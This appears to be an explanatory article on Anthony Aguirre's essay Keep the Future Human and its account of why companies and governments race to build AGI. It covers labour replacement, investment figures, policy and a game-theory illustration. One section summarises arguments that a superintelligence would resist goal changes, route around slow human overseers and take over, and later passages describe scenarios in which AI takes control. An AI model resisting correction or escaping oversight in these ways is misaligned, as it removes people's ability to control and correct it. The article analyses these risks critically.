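# Keep the Future Human's account of why companies are racing to build AGI

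## What is Keep the Future Human, and what race does it describe?

*Keep the Future Human* is a long essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can do. The American physicist Anthony Aguirre published it on 5 March 2025. He argues that nobody should build AGI, at least until its builders can guarantee that it is secure. Some of the world's largest companies are nonetheless trying to build it, and some governments see AGI as a contest between nations. In the sixth of the essay's ten chapters, "The race for AGI", Aguirre argues that companies are drawn to AGI because it could take over workers' jobs outright, that governments fear falling behind, and that every racer expects to hold the power such systems would bring.

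### The author and the text

Aguirre is a cosmologist by training. He wrote his doctoral thesis at Harvard in 2000 on dust and metals between galaxies, and at the University of California, Santa Cruz, he has worked on the early universe and the foundations of quantum mechanics. In 2015 he co-founded Metaculus, a website that pools users' forecasts. He also co-founded and now runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons.

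The institute campaigns for a halt to AGI development, and the essay is part of that campaign. The Keep the Future Human website opens with the sentence "We must not build AI to replace humans," so the essay is best read as advocacy. Its author does have unusual access to the people he describes. He writes that he can attest that, behind closed doors, companies and investors talk about replacing workers with none of the reticence they show in public. He is equally sure that certain military and national security leaders discuss how to get AGI first in their private meetings. He does not claim to have attended those meetings, and he names no speakers in either case, so this part of his evidence rests on his word. The rest comes from public documents, such as OpenAI's definition of AGI.

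Aguirre posted the first version of Keep the Future Human as a preprint in November 2023. The February 2024 version was titled "Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future", and he rewrote and renamed it in March 2025. His central proposal in both versions is not to build superhuman general-purpose AI and to limit the computation available for it. The 2025 version gave more prominence to companies' motives. In the 2024 abstract, Aguirre wrote about the dangers of such AI and the limits he wanted. He opened the 2025 abstract by calling AI "the core business strategy of many of the world's largest companies" and citing the hundreds of billions of dollars they invest each year. Several documents he cites on motives in 2025 did not exist a year earlier, including a US congressional commission's report calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

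The early chapters of the current version of Keep the Future Human explain how AI systems work and how close they are to AGI, the middle chapters cover the race and its likely results, and chapters 8 and 9 set out a plan for stopping. Chapter 5 ends with a feedback loop, which chapter 6 takes as its starting point. A successful AI product attracts investment, talent and competitors, which lead to better products, and AI systems have also begun to help build their successors. The loop explains why investment continues once AI works, but not why it should go to AGI in particular when other kinds of AI also sell.

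### AGI, superintelligence and Tool AI

AGI has usually meant AI at "human level", but Aguirre sees two problems with that definition. People's abilities differ enormously, so there is no single human level. Intelligence also has many dimensions, so an AI system could be far ahead of people in arithmetic and memory but still behind them in abstract reasoning. Commercial definitions can be even looser. He mentions leaked documents that reportedly showed that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its backer Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as AI that would bring in $100 billion for OpenAI.

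Keep the Future Human defines full AGI as a system that can perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and can also learn new skills and apply them in new fields. This is a high threshold, which no human meets. The essay compares such a system to the ten most capable people one knows of, combined into a single person who speaks a hundred languages, never tires and works for less than the minimum wage.

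He also rereads the three letters, as autonomous, general and intelligent:

- Autonomy is independence of action: how far a system can pursue a goal without a person directing or checking it.
- Generality is breadth, the range of tasks that a system can take on.
- Intelligence is competence at those tasks.

AGI combines high levels of intelligence, autonomy and generality, a combination only humans have at present. A system can have the first two without the third. For example, a program that plays Go beats every human player and picks its moves without help, so it is intelligent and autonomous within its game, but it can do nothing except play Go.

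Chatbots are general and increasingly intelligent, but they have lacked autonomy. For their first few years, they mostly answered questions and left the acting to their users. Aguirre attributes this partly to design but more to unreliability, because errors multiply over a long task. People do 20-step jobs all the time, but a system that gets each step right 97% of the time has only about a 54% chance (0.97^20) of finishing one without a mistake. He observed that by early 2025 the companies were shifting their efforts towards autonomy by building agents, systems to which a user can hand over a whole task.

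Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. As a bare minimum, Aguirre pictures many AGIs, each better than the best human expert, running at a hundred times human speed and coordinating closely. He thinks dealing with them would be closer to negotiating with a more advanced civilisation than to talking to another mind. In March 2025, he knew of no existing example of full AGI or superintelligence.

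Keep the Future Human proposes building "Tool AI" instead of AGI. Tool AI is capable but lacks the full combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, so it stays under human control. Examples include coding assistants, research tools, data-analysis systems, and agents that are competent but narrow. Tool AI can be quite general, up to about the level of an ordinary professional, provided people can be sure of controlling it. The paper calls the limits beyond which nobody should build "the Gates". Closing them means deciding not to build AGI or superintelligence, and the paper proposes enforcing that decision mainly through caps on computing power and stricter legal liability.

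In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre predicts that Tool AI would still be an enormous business, since smaller models also need huge quantities of specialised chips and companies would put their resources into improving those models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who endorsed the essay, summarised it in three claims: creating AGI is suicidal, people are doing it for the enormous benefits they expect, and those benefits are available without it. If tools would bring most of the benefits at much less risk, anyone who accepts the third claim has to explain why companies are pursuing AGI anyway.

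### The race in chapter 6

The chapter first describes a change in who works on AI. Until about 2020, Aguirre writes, AI was largely an academic problem, pursued by people who were curious about intelligence and wanted to recreate it in a machine. Most gave little thought to benefits or dangers. When asked what AI was for, they might give a rather vague list of new medicines, new materials and better science. Aguirre admires these goals and asks only whether they require AGI or could be reached with other AI.

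Companies then took over AI development. Private investment in AI began to boom in 2018 and 2019, overtook public investment around then, and has far outpaced it since. AI became a matter of engineering and products, and Aguirre writes that researchers "are no longer in charge of the process". Large companies back even the developers that look small, so his list of the leading firms pairs Anthropic with Amazon and OpenAI with Microsoft.

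Keep the Future Human then considers each racer in turn, and Aguirre pairs a motive they state openly with one he believes they mostly keep to themselves. Companies say that AI will make society more productive and earn them profits, and he accepts that they mean it. A general-purpose technology is exceptionally valuable because its owner can enter every sector at once. Aguirre grants that some executives surely see AI as the next digital product after search engines, social media and phones. None of this requires AGI, but he argues that replacing workers does, since that takes AI that can do a worker's whole job.

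Governments speak of economic and scientific leadership, arguing that AGI could speed up research and growth so much that no major power can risk coming second. Aguirre sees a deeper military motive, which is the fear that the first country to get AGI would gain a lead its rivals could never close. He calls the result a classic arms race and the thinking behind it "deeply flawed" because, he argues, a state that built AGI probably could not control it.

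A third group deliberately pursues full AGI and superintelligence, and sees productivity and growth as just the start. Aguirre lists nine things its members have in mind but seldom say aloud. He regards cures for disease, an end to ageing and new energy sources such as fusion as very likely good, and asks only whether getting them sooner is worth the risk. Genetic redesign of humans and other organisms, molecular manufacturing, mind uploading (the transfer of a person's mind to a computer) and exotic physics or space technology could all do great good or great harm. He thinks people would find these technologies incredibly hard to manage if they arrived suddenly, and would probably have to let AI manage them.

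Keep the Future Human objects to the last two aims, superhuman advice and superhuman planning, for a different reason. An adviser much more capable than the person it advises is in practice giving orders, because the person cannot properly follow the reasons behind its recommendations. Even if the adviser explains them, the person cannot tell whether it could have made an equally persuasive case for doing something else.

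Aguirre adds a tenth motive, power, to these nine, and it unites the others. He sums up the racers' shared belief as "intelligence = power". Each expects to be the best holder of this power and to keep it. Companies see themselves as responsible stewards acting for their shareholders and for humanity, while nations see themselves as guardians who must keep a hostile state from getting that power first. On this account, both want to decide who may use AGI and superintelligence and for what.

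Aguirre grants that competition usually prevents monopoly, lowers costs and lets developers monitor one another. With AGI, he thinks these benefits have to be weighed against the pressure to cut back on safety. He ends the chapter by warning that the race makes certain risks nearly inevitable unless something decisive interrupts it.

### Later versions of the diagnosis

Aguirre has returned to the subject twice, including in "Control Inversion", a second long essay published on 6 November 2025. It expands on a point that chapter 6 made only briefly against the governments' reasoning, that superintelligent AI would absorb power from the people who build it. He therefore argues, in a line quoted by the newsletter Import AI, that "a race to build AGI and superintelligence is ultimately self-defeating". He attributes the same motives to the racers as before, but now puts more emphasis on why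 none of them would get what they want.

The 2026 essay series "A Better Path for AI" revises this account, and Aguirre now distinguishes four races, for attention, attachment, automation and superintelligence. He discussed the series in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* (11 May 2026). The Institute presents all four races as ways AI can concentrate power and undermine people's control over their own lives.

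Two of the four races have counterparts in chapter 6. The race for automation corresponds to the replacement of workers, and the race for superintelligence to the pursuit of power. The other two, attention and attachment, were not previously presented as races. Attention refers to social media's long-standing competition for users' time. Attachment appears to mean the emotional bonds that people form with chatbots, the subject of an October 2026 episode of the institute's podcast. The 2025 chapter mentioned social media only as an earlier product whose risks AI would repeat on a larger scale, and the next chapter included manipulation among the consequences of AGI. Aguirre now counts the competition for people's time and affection among the forces driving AI development.

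This widens his complaint considerably, because neither of these races needs AGI. A chatbot with hardly any autonomy can keep people talking or win their affection, so the complaint now also covers products well inside the Gates. In 2025 he was fairly relaxed about such systems. He wrote that most users experienced them as a smart but limited temporary worker, and that they had fitted in "relatively smoothly". The meaning of "replacement" seems to have broadened too. The institute describes the whole series as a case against "races to replace people", and in the race for attachment, AI would presumably replace friends and partners more than employees.

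His alternative is still tools under human control, backed by legal liability, but he now asks for "purpose-built" tools, along with limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation. "Purpose-built" suggests something narrower than the Tool AI of 2025, which could include general-purpose assistants. A narrower proposal would fit the longer list of races, since general-purpose chatbots can compete for users' attention and affection in ways that single-purpose tools mostly cannot.

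## Do companies want AGI because it can replace workers?

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre argues that companies pursue AGI, and not just tools, because AGI could replace workers one for one. His argument has five steps.

1. Companies openly cite productivity and profit.
2. Tools bring both, so these motives do not explain AGI.
3. Only AGI can do a worker's whole job. Lesser AI can help workers, make them more productive or even displace some of them, but it cannot fully stand in for them.
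4. Wages make up a large part of a world economy worth about $100 trillion a year, so capturing even a fraction of them would bring in trillions.
5. Employers will pay thousands of dollars a year to replace a worker, but people will not pay that much for a tool that helps them work.

The third step is too strong as it stands. Machines replaced whole occupations long before AGI was in prospect. *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post, gives the example of telephone switchboard operators. Tools can also eliminate jobs indirectly, since a firm whose programmers become twice as productive may keep only half of them. However, an automatic telephone exchange could replace only operators, whereas a single AGI could take over almost any job that people do from behind a computer. Aguirre excludes only desk jobs that involve much in-person contact outside the organisation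 or legal responsibility to outsiders. An AGI's owner could therefore sell one product to nearly every office occupation, which no earlier labour-saving machine has made possible.

### The evidence of motive

Aguirre's main evidence is OpenAI's definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system could replace many workers. But the definition does not show that OpenAI wants AGI for that purpose, because OpenAI could have chosen paid work as a convenient measure of ability.

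Aguirre notes in his footnotes that DeepMind (now part of Google), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all founded to build AGI, and that DeepMind's stated mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. These companies had the goal before they had much to sell. The prospect of replacing workers may therefore better explain why investors pay for AGI than why the founders wanted it.

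Aguirre's second piece of evidence comes from Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young companies and publishes lists of the businesses it would like to fund. One list contrasted ordinary business software, which made workers "incrementally more efficient", with AI agents that would "automate the work entirely". Y Combinator thought this opportunity might produce another hundred companies worth at least $1 billion each. This is direct evidence that some investors want to replace workers. But Y Combinator was asking for "vertical" agents, which are built for a single industry. If these can automate the work entirely, companies do not need AGI to replace workers. The quotation therefore supports Aguirre's claim about motive but weakens the third step of his argument.

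The private conversations that *Keep the Future Human* reports would be its strongest evidence if anyone could check them. By late 2026 its case depended on them much less, because public discussion of AI shares had come to include the link between AI revenue and wages.

### How big is the prize?

Suppose, purely for illustration, that wages make up half of the $100 trillion economy and that AI takes over a tenth of the work they pay for. Employers now spend $5 trillion a year on that work. If AI companies charged a fifth of that, they would earn $1 trillion a year and employers would save $4 trillion. If they could charge the full wage cost, they would earn $5 trillion and employers would save nothing.

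The price would depend on competition. A company with no rivals could charge almost as much for its AI as the worker it replaces costs. If several companies sell equally good systems, each has a reason to undercut the others until the price approaches the cost of running the AI, and most of the gain goes to employers and their customers. The economist Brad DeLong expects something like this, arguing in *(VERY PARTIAL-)CROSSPOST* that nobody will make a super-fortune selling language models because "the moats are shallow", meaning that rivals can always offer a near-equivalent model. He adds that he once said the same about Google and Facebook and was very wrong.

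AGI could also be more attractive to a company if its current model is easy to copy. Such a company can keep its prices up only by staying ahead, so competition might push it to build more capable systems even while reducing the profit from each one.

Aguirre cites work by the economist Anton Korinek in which wages rise while automation is partial and then collapse. While machines can do only some tasks, the economy produces more and still needs people for the rest, so their work becomes more valuable. Once machines can do nearly everything, people have to compete with them on price. This supports Aguirre's distinction between tools and AGI, but it also limits how much an AI company could earn by replacing workers, because it could not keep charging the old wage for a job that people would now do for much less.

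### What are investors paying for?

Aguirre mentions investors only in passing, though he writes that they are pouring money into AGI "even more so" than the companies are. The financing of 2026 gives a better idea of the return they expect than the feedback loop in his fifth chapter, which does not show it.

The sums are very large. Meta planned capital spending of $125–145 billion for the year, well over half of its expected revenue, according to the technology analyst Benedict Evans (*31 June 2026*, 2026). Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). It began trading at a value of $1.5 trillion despite fears of an AI bubble (Scripps News, *Anthropic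 begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, filed confidentially for its own listing in June (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, 2026). Parekh's daily newsletter *AI* (2026) put the expected listing date in 2027.

Anthropic's reported pitch to investors comes close to Aguirre's fourth step. In August, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company was preparing to tell investors its market was worth more than $30 trillion a year. A total addressable market is the revenue a company would earn if it captured every possible sale. Anthropic reportedly based the figure on all the work that AI models could do, rather than on what businesses now spend on software. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, told Nolan that the market for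 such products "is essentially the labor market for that work output". In the illustration above, $30 trillion would be three-fifths of the world's wages.

Companies choose such figures to impress, so they are better evidence of what sells shares than of what a company expects to earn. SpaceX, which owns xAI, claimed a market of $28.5 trillion before its listing, and Uber claimed $6 trillion in 2019 by counting the mileage of all private cars and public transport. One newsletter writer called Anthropic's figure nonsense because the US economy produces $32.5 trillion a year. Brunicki expects professional investors to treat Anthropic's figure as a kind of mission statement and to look instead at nearer targets, such as the company's reported ambition of almost $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade.

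Anthropic is the easiest company to use to check whether tools alone could repay this money, because it has published its accounts. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times the figure a year earlier. In the second quarter, the company took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, the chips and data centres that run its models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. Anthropic earned all of this with systems short of full AGI, although its newer agents are much more autonomous than the chatbots Aguirre described in 2025.

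Anthropic's future bills are larger. Tully counts $630 billion in contracts for computing capacity, of which Anthropic cannot cancel 70%, or $441 billion. Mowshowitz puts its total commitments at about $800 billion. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would need more than six years of revenue to cover the $441 billion alone, so it has to keep growing quickly. But it could do that without replacing workers. Suppose that shareholders want annual profits equal to 4% of the $1.5 trillion valuation, and that Anthropic keeps 30 cents of every dollar of sales. It would then need $200 billion in annual revenue. It could get that by selling a $2,000-a-year tool to 100 million people, which is a lot of customers, but none of them would have to lose their job.

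By the same calculation, Anthropic and OpenAI together would need about $314 billion a year, or 157 million customers. Google, Meta and others would compete for the same people, and price cuts would raise the number needed. So tools could plausibly repay one or two of the leading companies at their 2026 prices, but repaying all of them seems less likely.

The share price is not enough to establish what investors believe. An investor who was certain that Anthropic would become a successful toolmaker might value it at $1.5 trillion, but so might one who saw a 90% chance of a toolmaker worth $550 billion and a 10% chance of a $10 trillion company that replaces workers on a large scale. As Axios noted, most institutional investors also in effect buy into all the big AI companies at once, so they don't need a view on which kind of product will win.

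### What do customers buy?

The fifth step of Aguirre's argument, about who will pay, has not held up well. When he published the essay, OpenAI was already selling a ChatGPT subscription for $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, mostly to people who wanted help with their own work. Businesses spend far more. Tully reports that 11,900 of them were each bringing Anthropic more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. A firm with fifty programmers passes $100,000 if it spends just over $2,000 on each of them. Employers will evidently pay thousands of dollars per worker for a good enough tool if the worker is expensive enough.

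This removes one reason to think that companies must build AGI to find customers who will pay a lot. It does not refute the rest of the argument, because an employer might pay much more for AI that replaces workers.

Revenue figures also do not show how businesses use the AI they buy, but Anthropic's usage data from September 2025 partly do. In 77% of the business use that came through its programming interface, customers handed over a whole task instead of working through it with the model, compared with about half of the use in its chat app. Businesses that build Claude into their own systems were therefore mostly automating tasks, but a job usually consists of many tasks. In an interview series described in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, Google's James Manyika explained why tasks are much easier to automate than jobs, and Aaron Levie, who runs the software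 company Box, argued that the "last mile" of human labour will resist automation.

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2024, predicted around that year that AI would take over no more than 5% of human work within ten years. He assumed that by the end of the decade AI could automate simple office and cognitive tasks making up about 20% of the US economy's work, and that employers would automate about a quarter of that. He has since conceded that models improved much faster than he and many others expected. This casts more doubt on the 20% than on the quarter, which he based on how slowly electricity, computers and other technologies spread. If his 5% held worldwide, it would halve the earlier sum, to between $0.5 trillion and $2.5 trillion a year. Even under his pessimistic forecast, the sum would be many times larger than Anthropic's current revenue.

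### Other explanations for the push to automate

The journalist Garrison Lovely gives an account close to Aguirre's in a book on the race to replace workers. In October 2026, he was a guest of Aguirre's institute, the Future of Life Institute, on *The Trillion-Dollar AI Race to Replace Us (with Garrison Lovely)*. Other writers agree that AI companies aim to replace workers but doubt that the size of the potential reward explains why.

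DeLong suggests that the established companies have a defensive motive. He thinks Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft are spending heavily to make sure that no company like Anthropic or OpenAI survives to threaten them. Fear of losing its existing market would be enough reason for such a company to spend, even if it didn't believe in a $30 trillion market.

Acemoglu offers four explanations in a July 2026 essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, available in Huxiu's Chinese translation (2026). He says the largest companies already have business models built on selling software and advertising, and a highly concentrated market holds back newcomers who might try something else. He also thinks the industry has an ideological fixation on superhuman machines and AGI, and that its leaders generally undervalue human skill. He made a similar complaint in June, describing the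 big AI companies as having concentrated ownership and a business model that extracts data and attention (Fortune, 2026).

Aguirre believes that companies are pursuing profit, but Acemoglu thinks they are partly mistaken about what will be profitable. In a comment quoted in MIT's *AI agents are not your coworkers*, Acemoglu called AI agents marketed as replacements for people "a losing proposition". He expects AI that extends workers' abilities to raise productivity more than full automation would.

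Both could be right, because the most productive kind of AI may not be the most profitable to sell. When AI replaces a worker, the employer saves a whole salary and can pay part of it to the AI company. If AI instead makes a worker more skilled, some of the gain may go to the worker as higher pay, which leaves less for the AI company. An AI company could therefore prefer replacement even if the economy would do better with tools that assist workers.

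In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), the Stanford economist Gabriel Unger and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan put more weight on the culture of computer science. They trace the bias towards automation partly to economic incentives and partly to the field's intellectual habits. They argue that many computer scientists assume AI naturally develops towards doing everything a person can do. Researchers therefore judge a system by its final output and pay little attention to whether a person could follow or change the steps along the way.

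Unger and Narayanan illustrate this with a thought experiment about programming. AI systems learned to code from public archives that record every stage of a program's development, so they write code that programmers can read and revise. If open-source software had never existed, developers might have trained them to produce finished programs that nobody could inspect. Unger and Narayanan think such systems would have replaced software engineers instead of amplifying their abilities. If they are right, whether AI replaces people depends on how companies design it as well as on how capable it is, which is a problem for Aguirre's claim that replacement is specific to AGI. But they also describe a rush to record how people in other occupations do their jobs, and say that Meta is studying its employees "the better to replace them". This is the motive Aguirre describes, although Meta could have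 used the same recordings to build tools.

Anthropic's prospectus suggests another reason for wanting more than tools. Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Such a system could replace Anthropic's own researchers first, but the point would be to speed up their research, not to save on their salaries. Outside shareholders would find it hard to change course because, under the governance rules in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders' company holds 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. The prospect of replacing workers may help Anthropic raise money, but the people who decide how to spend it also want to stay ahead of their competitors.

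## Why do governments join the race, and can anyone win it?

Governments fear losing to their rivals, much as Anthropic does. Officials might prefer that nobody build AGI but still support building it so that a hostile country doesn't have it alone. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre identifies this fear as the military motive behind official talk of economic and scientific leadership.

### What governments want from AGI

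His main evidence is a recommendation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report each year on the security implications of trade with China. In its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), the commission urged Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to the news site MeriTalk, this was the top one of its 32 recommendations. The commission defined AGI about as strictly as Aguirre does, as systems that equal or surpass people in every cognitive field.

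Aguirre remarks that the report contained surprisingly little justification for the proposal. According to *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024), the commission stressed partnerships between government and companies but offered no specific investment strategy. The article quoted one argument for the idea, that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. This supports leading in AI generally but does not explain why the lead has to be in AGI.

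The commission only advises Congress, so its recommendation shows that an official body supported the idea, not that the government had adopted it. The commission's focus also seems to have shifted since then. It made 30 recommendations in November 2026, and the AI proposals in Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), concern security checks on Chinese models and limits on chip exports, not a programme to build AGI.

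Aguirre gives no source for his claim that security leaders privately ask how to get AGI first, but by 2026 the Pentagon's leadership was saying something similar in public. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy declaring that moving too slowly had become riskier than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

This supports Aguirre on the desire for speed, but the strategy covers military AI in general. An expert quoted in the same article argued that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to the side that deploys them faster and connects them better to its data and command systems. A three-month lead in models could disappear quickly. A general who agreed would spend money on deployment and could manage without AGI.

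### The power motive

Aguirre lists nine aims for superintelligence, such as cures for disease, and then adds power. He says people seldom state the nine openly. That isn't quite right for the attractive ones, since he himself cites a long published essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that sets out a hopeful vision of AGI.

The desire for power is harder to document as a motive. Aguirre calls it "abundantly clear" that the racers equate intelligence with power, but he quotes none of them saying so. A better argument, at least for states, is that a cure for cancer helps a country's citizens whoever discovers it, so a government that wanted only the cures would have little reason to insist on being first. A government that does insist must also want something that only the leader gets, such as a dominant industry, military superiority or a say in who may use the technology.

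### Rivalry with China as a shield

In a footnote, Aguirre accuses companies of using this rivalry to resist any constraint on AI development. His example is Meta's *Approach to Frontier AI*, a policy document which argued that America must cement its lead in technology, economic growth and national security, and that Meta should help by openly releasing its most powerful models. Anyone, including America's adversaries, can download an open model, so Aguirre thinks the argument does not even make basic sense.

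Chinese developers did benefit from Meta's openness. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the same commission, lists Meta's Llama 3 among the bases for R1, the model with which the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry in January 2025. But whether Meta's position was absurd depends on what the countries are competing for. Giving AGI away forfeits the lead in a race to build it, but giving models away may be a good way to win the most users.

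Chinese companies have done well by releasing their models openly. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution who testified to a House committee in April, said that Alibaba's open Qwen models had overtaken Llama in popularity. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make the world dependent on Chinese AI, and called for an American alternative. Meta originally made a similar case for open release, but it may have lost faith in the approach, since Luong cites reports from 2025 that the company was considering keeping its next flagship model closed.

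One example cannot show that companies generally argue in bad faith. Executives may sincerely fear Chinese AI and also welcome how that fear helps them avoid regulation. Not all senior figures use this fear to resist regulation. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd".

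### Would AGI obey whoever builds it?

Aguirre's central objection is that all the racers, honest or dishonest, assume that AGI will do what its owner wants. He argues the opposite in "Control Inversion". He defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He then gives three reasons why people would not have this control over a superintelligence.

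One reason *Keep the Future Human* gives for doubting that anyone can win is that a superintelligence would work against attempts to control it. A system with its own goals has reason to resist anyone who tries to change them, and a superintelligence would be faster and better at strategy than the people trying. Restraints that worked at first would therefore not hold for long.

Aguirre's next argument applies even to an AI whose goals are good. He imagines a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company goes through 400 hours, or ten ordinary working weeks. The staff cannot wait that long for every decision, so they find ways to work around the boss. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, one of the racing companies, calls this analogy "quite persuasive" in his newsletter, Import AI, and says such arguments are getting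 harder to rebut.

The last reason is that companies and states in a hurry cut corners on control, and economic pressure pushes them to hand over more and more decisions to AI.

Aguirre distinguishes control from alignment, which roughly means that an AI system's goals match what people want. The distinction matters to the race because a state seeking an advantage over its rivals needs control. An aligned superintelligence that refused to help one country dominate another might be good for the world, but it would be useless as a weapon. He concludes that the race would only determine who first builds a superintelligence that no one can control.

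One weak point in this case is that Keep the Future Human relies on Ashby's law, a result from control theory. Roughly stated, the law is that a controller needs as many settings as the thing it controls has ways to vary. But people often need to control only a few outcomes. A passenger can stop a train with the emergency brake without understanding the engine. Aguirre would have to reply that a superintelligence, unlike a train, could see someone reaching for the brake and stop them.

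Companies hope to solve this problem by having each generation of AI supervise the next. Aguirre compares this to a fern trying to run General Motors through a chain of people. The fern charms a first-grader, who writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the company's chief executive. Each handover may seem to work, but General Motors will do what the fern wants only if its leaders happen to care about ferns. Aguirre admits that the formal results on uncontrollability are less thorough than proofs in pure mathematics, and that developers working with extreme care might one day build a controllable superintelligence from formally verified systems, whose behaviour can be proven in advance.

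The gap between AGI and superintelligence matters more for governments. Aguirre grants that there is a case that AI at the level of human experts could be manageable, much as clever people are. A state might therefore hope to use obedient AGI to stop its rivals and then not build superintelligence itself. He thinks the period in which this could work would be short, because AGI could improve itself and competition would push its owners to let it. So the argument that nobody can win depends both on how quickly superintelligence would follow AGI and on whether people could control superintelligence.

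### Four ways a race could end

Keep the Future Human lists four ways the race could end. Aguirre wants only one of them, in which the racers stop, either by agreement or because someone makes them. A government could stop its own companies, but stopping countries would take unprecedented cooperation. He expects people to answer any proposal for caution by saying that the other side will rush ahead.

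Somebody could also win the race, but building AGI first would not be enough, since the others would soon have it too. The winner would need a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to stop all rivals from catching up. In a footnote, Aguirre dismisses each way of using such a lead. He argues that military force means war and that cyberattacks would escalate into war. He calls the idea that AGI could talk rivals into stopping "magical thinking", and suggests that only gullible people would expect it to buy them out. Mahmood, a witness at the same hearing as Chan, put China about seven months behind the United States. By that estimate, an American winner would have roughly seven months to stop a nuclear-armed state.

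The rivals might not wait to find out, and might instead destroy each other's capacity to race. This could begin with sabotage of training runs or attacks on chip factories. Aguirre thinks the attacks would end only when nobody could race any longer or nobody could attack. Since each side would believe its survival was at stake, he expects the result would be a catastrophic war.

Finally, several racers might reach superintelligence at about the same time. Because they had rushed, they would have had little time to work on control, so the AI systems would probably take over. If the racers did keep control, hostile powers would all have extremely powerful weapons, and Aguirre writes that this "looks like war again".

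These endings rule out a human winner less firmly than he suggests. Hostile states have held nuclear weapons for decades without using them on one another, so powers with obedient AGI might reach a similar uneasy balance. A country could also gain a large economic lead without disabling its rivals. And a rival would attack only if it recognised the danger in time and thought an attack would work. His case that no human can win therefore depends mostly on his argument about control.

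### A two-player illustration

A simple game with invented numbers shows how much the payoff from racing depends on control. Two countries each decide whether to race for AGI or hold back. Let p be the chance that AGI stays under human control. If it does not, neither country gets anything from the race. The table shows a country's expected payoff from each choice.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
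|---|---|---|
| **The country holds back** | 3 | p |
| **The country races** | 4p | 2p |

If control is certain (p = 1), each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. So both countries race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

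At p = 0.5, a country should do whatever it expects its rival to do. If the rival holds back, the country gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing. If the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0.5 by holding back. A country unsure of its rival should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that the rival will. The general formula for this minimum chance is p ÷ (3 − 3p), which rises to one in two at p = 0.6. Above p = 0.75, even certainty that the rival will hold back is not enough.

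At p = 0, nobody gains by racing, and a country that races alone gives up 3 and gets nothing in return. Aguirre believes the race to superintelligence is close to this case, and he hopes governments will come to see it as a "suicide race". He points to the late Cold War, when the superpowers realised that nuclear winter would ruin an attacker even without retaliation, and then agreed to large cuts in their arsenals.

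A government's choice depends more on its estimate of p than on the true value. Suppose Washington puts p at 0.5 and Beijing puts it at 0.9. Beijing will race regardless, and if Washington knows this, it will race too, even though it would prefer mutual restraint. Aguirre therefore has to convince every serious racer. Progress on safety could backfire, because raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 would make racing the better choice for both.

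Verification, or checking what the other side is doing, helps most when p is in the middle of its range. At p = 0.5, inspections that raised a country's confidence in its rival from 20% to 50% would change its best choice from racing to holding back. At p = 1, inspections alone would achieve nothing, because each side would want to cheat even if it knew the other was honest. An agreement would also need penalties.

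The numbers are based on the assumption that living under a rival's AGI is bad, but better than AI that nobody controls. If a government thought both equally bad, its payoff for holding back while the rival raced would be 0, not p. At p = 0.5, it would then hold back only if it saw at least a one in two chance that the rival would too, rather than one in three. Greater fear of the rival therefore makes restraint harder, even if nobody's view of the technology changes.

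### Is China sprinting towards AGI?

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and are not aiming for AGI. American supporters of a sprint often assume, by contrast, that China is already in one. China's national AI plans have focused on using AI across the economy since 2017, and the spending also fits Chan's description. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in three years, whereas four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

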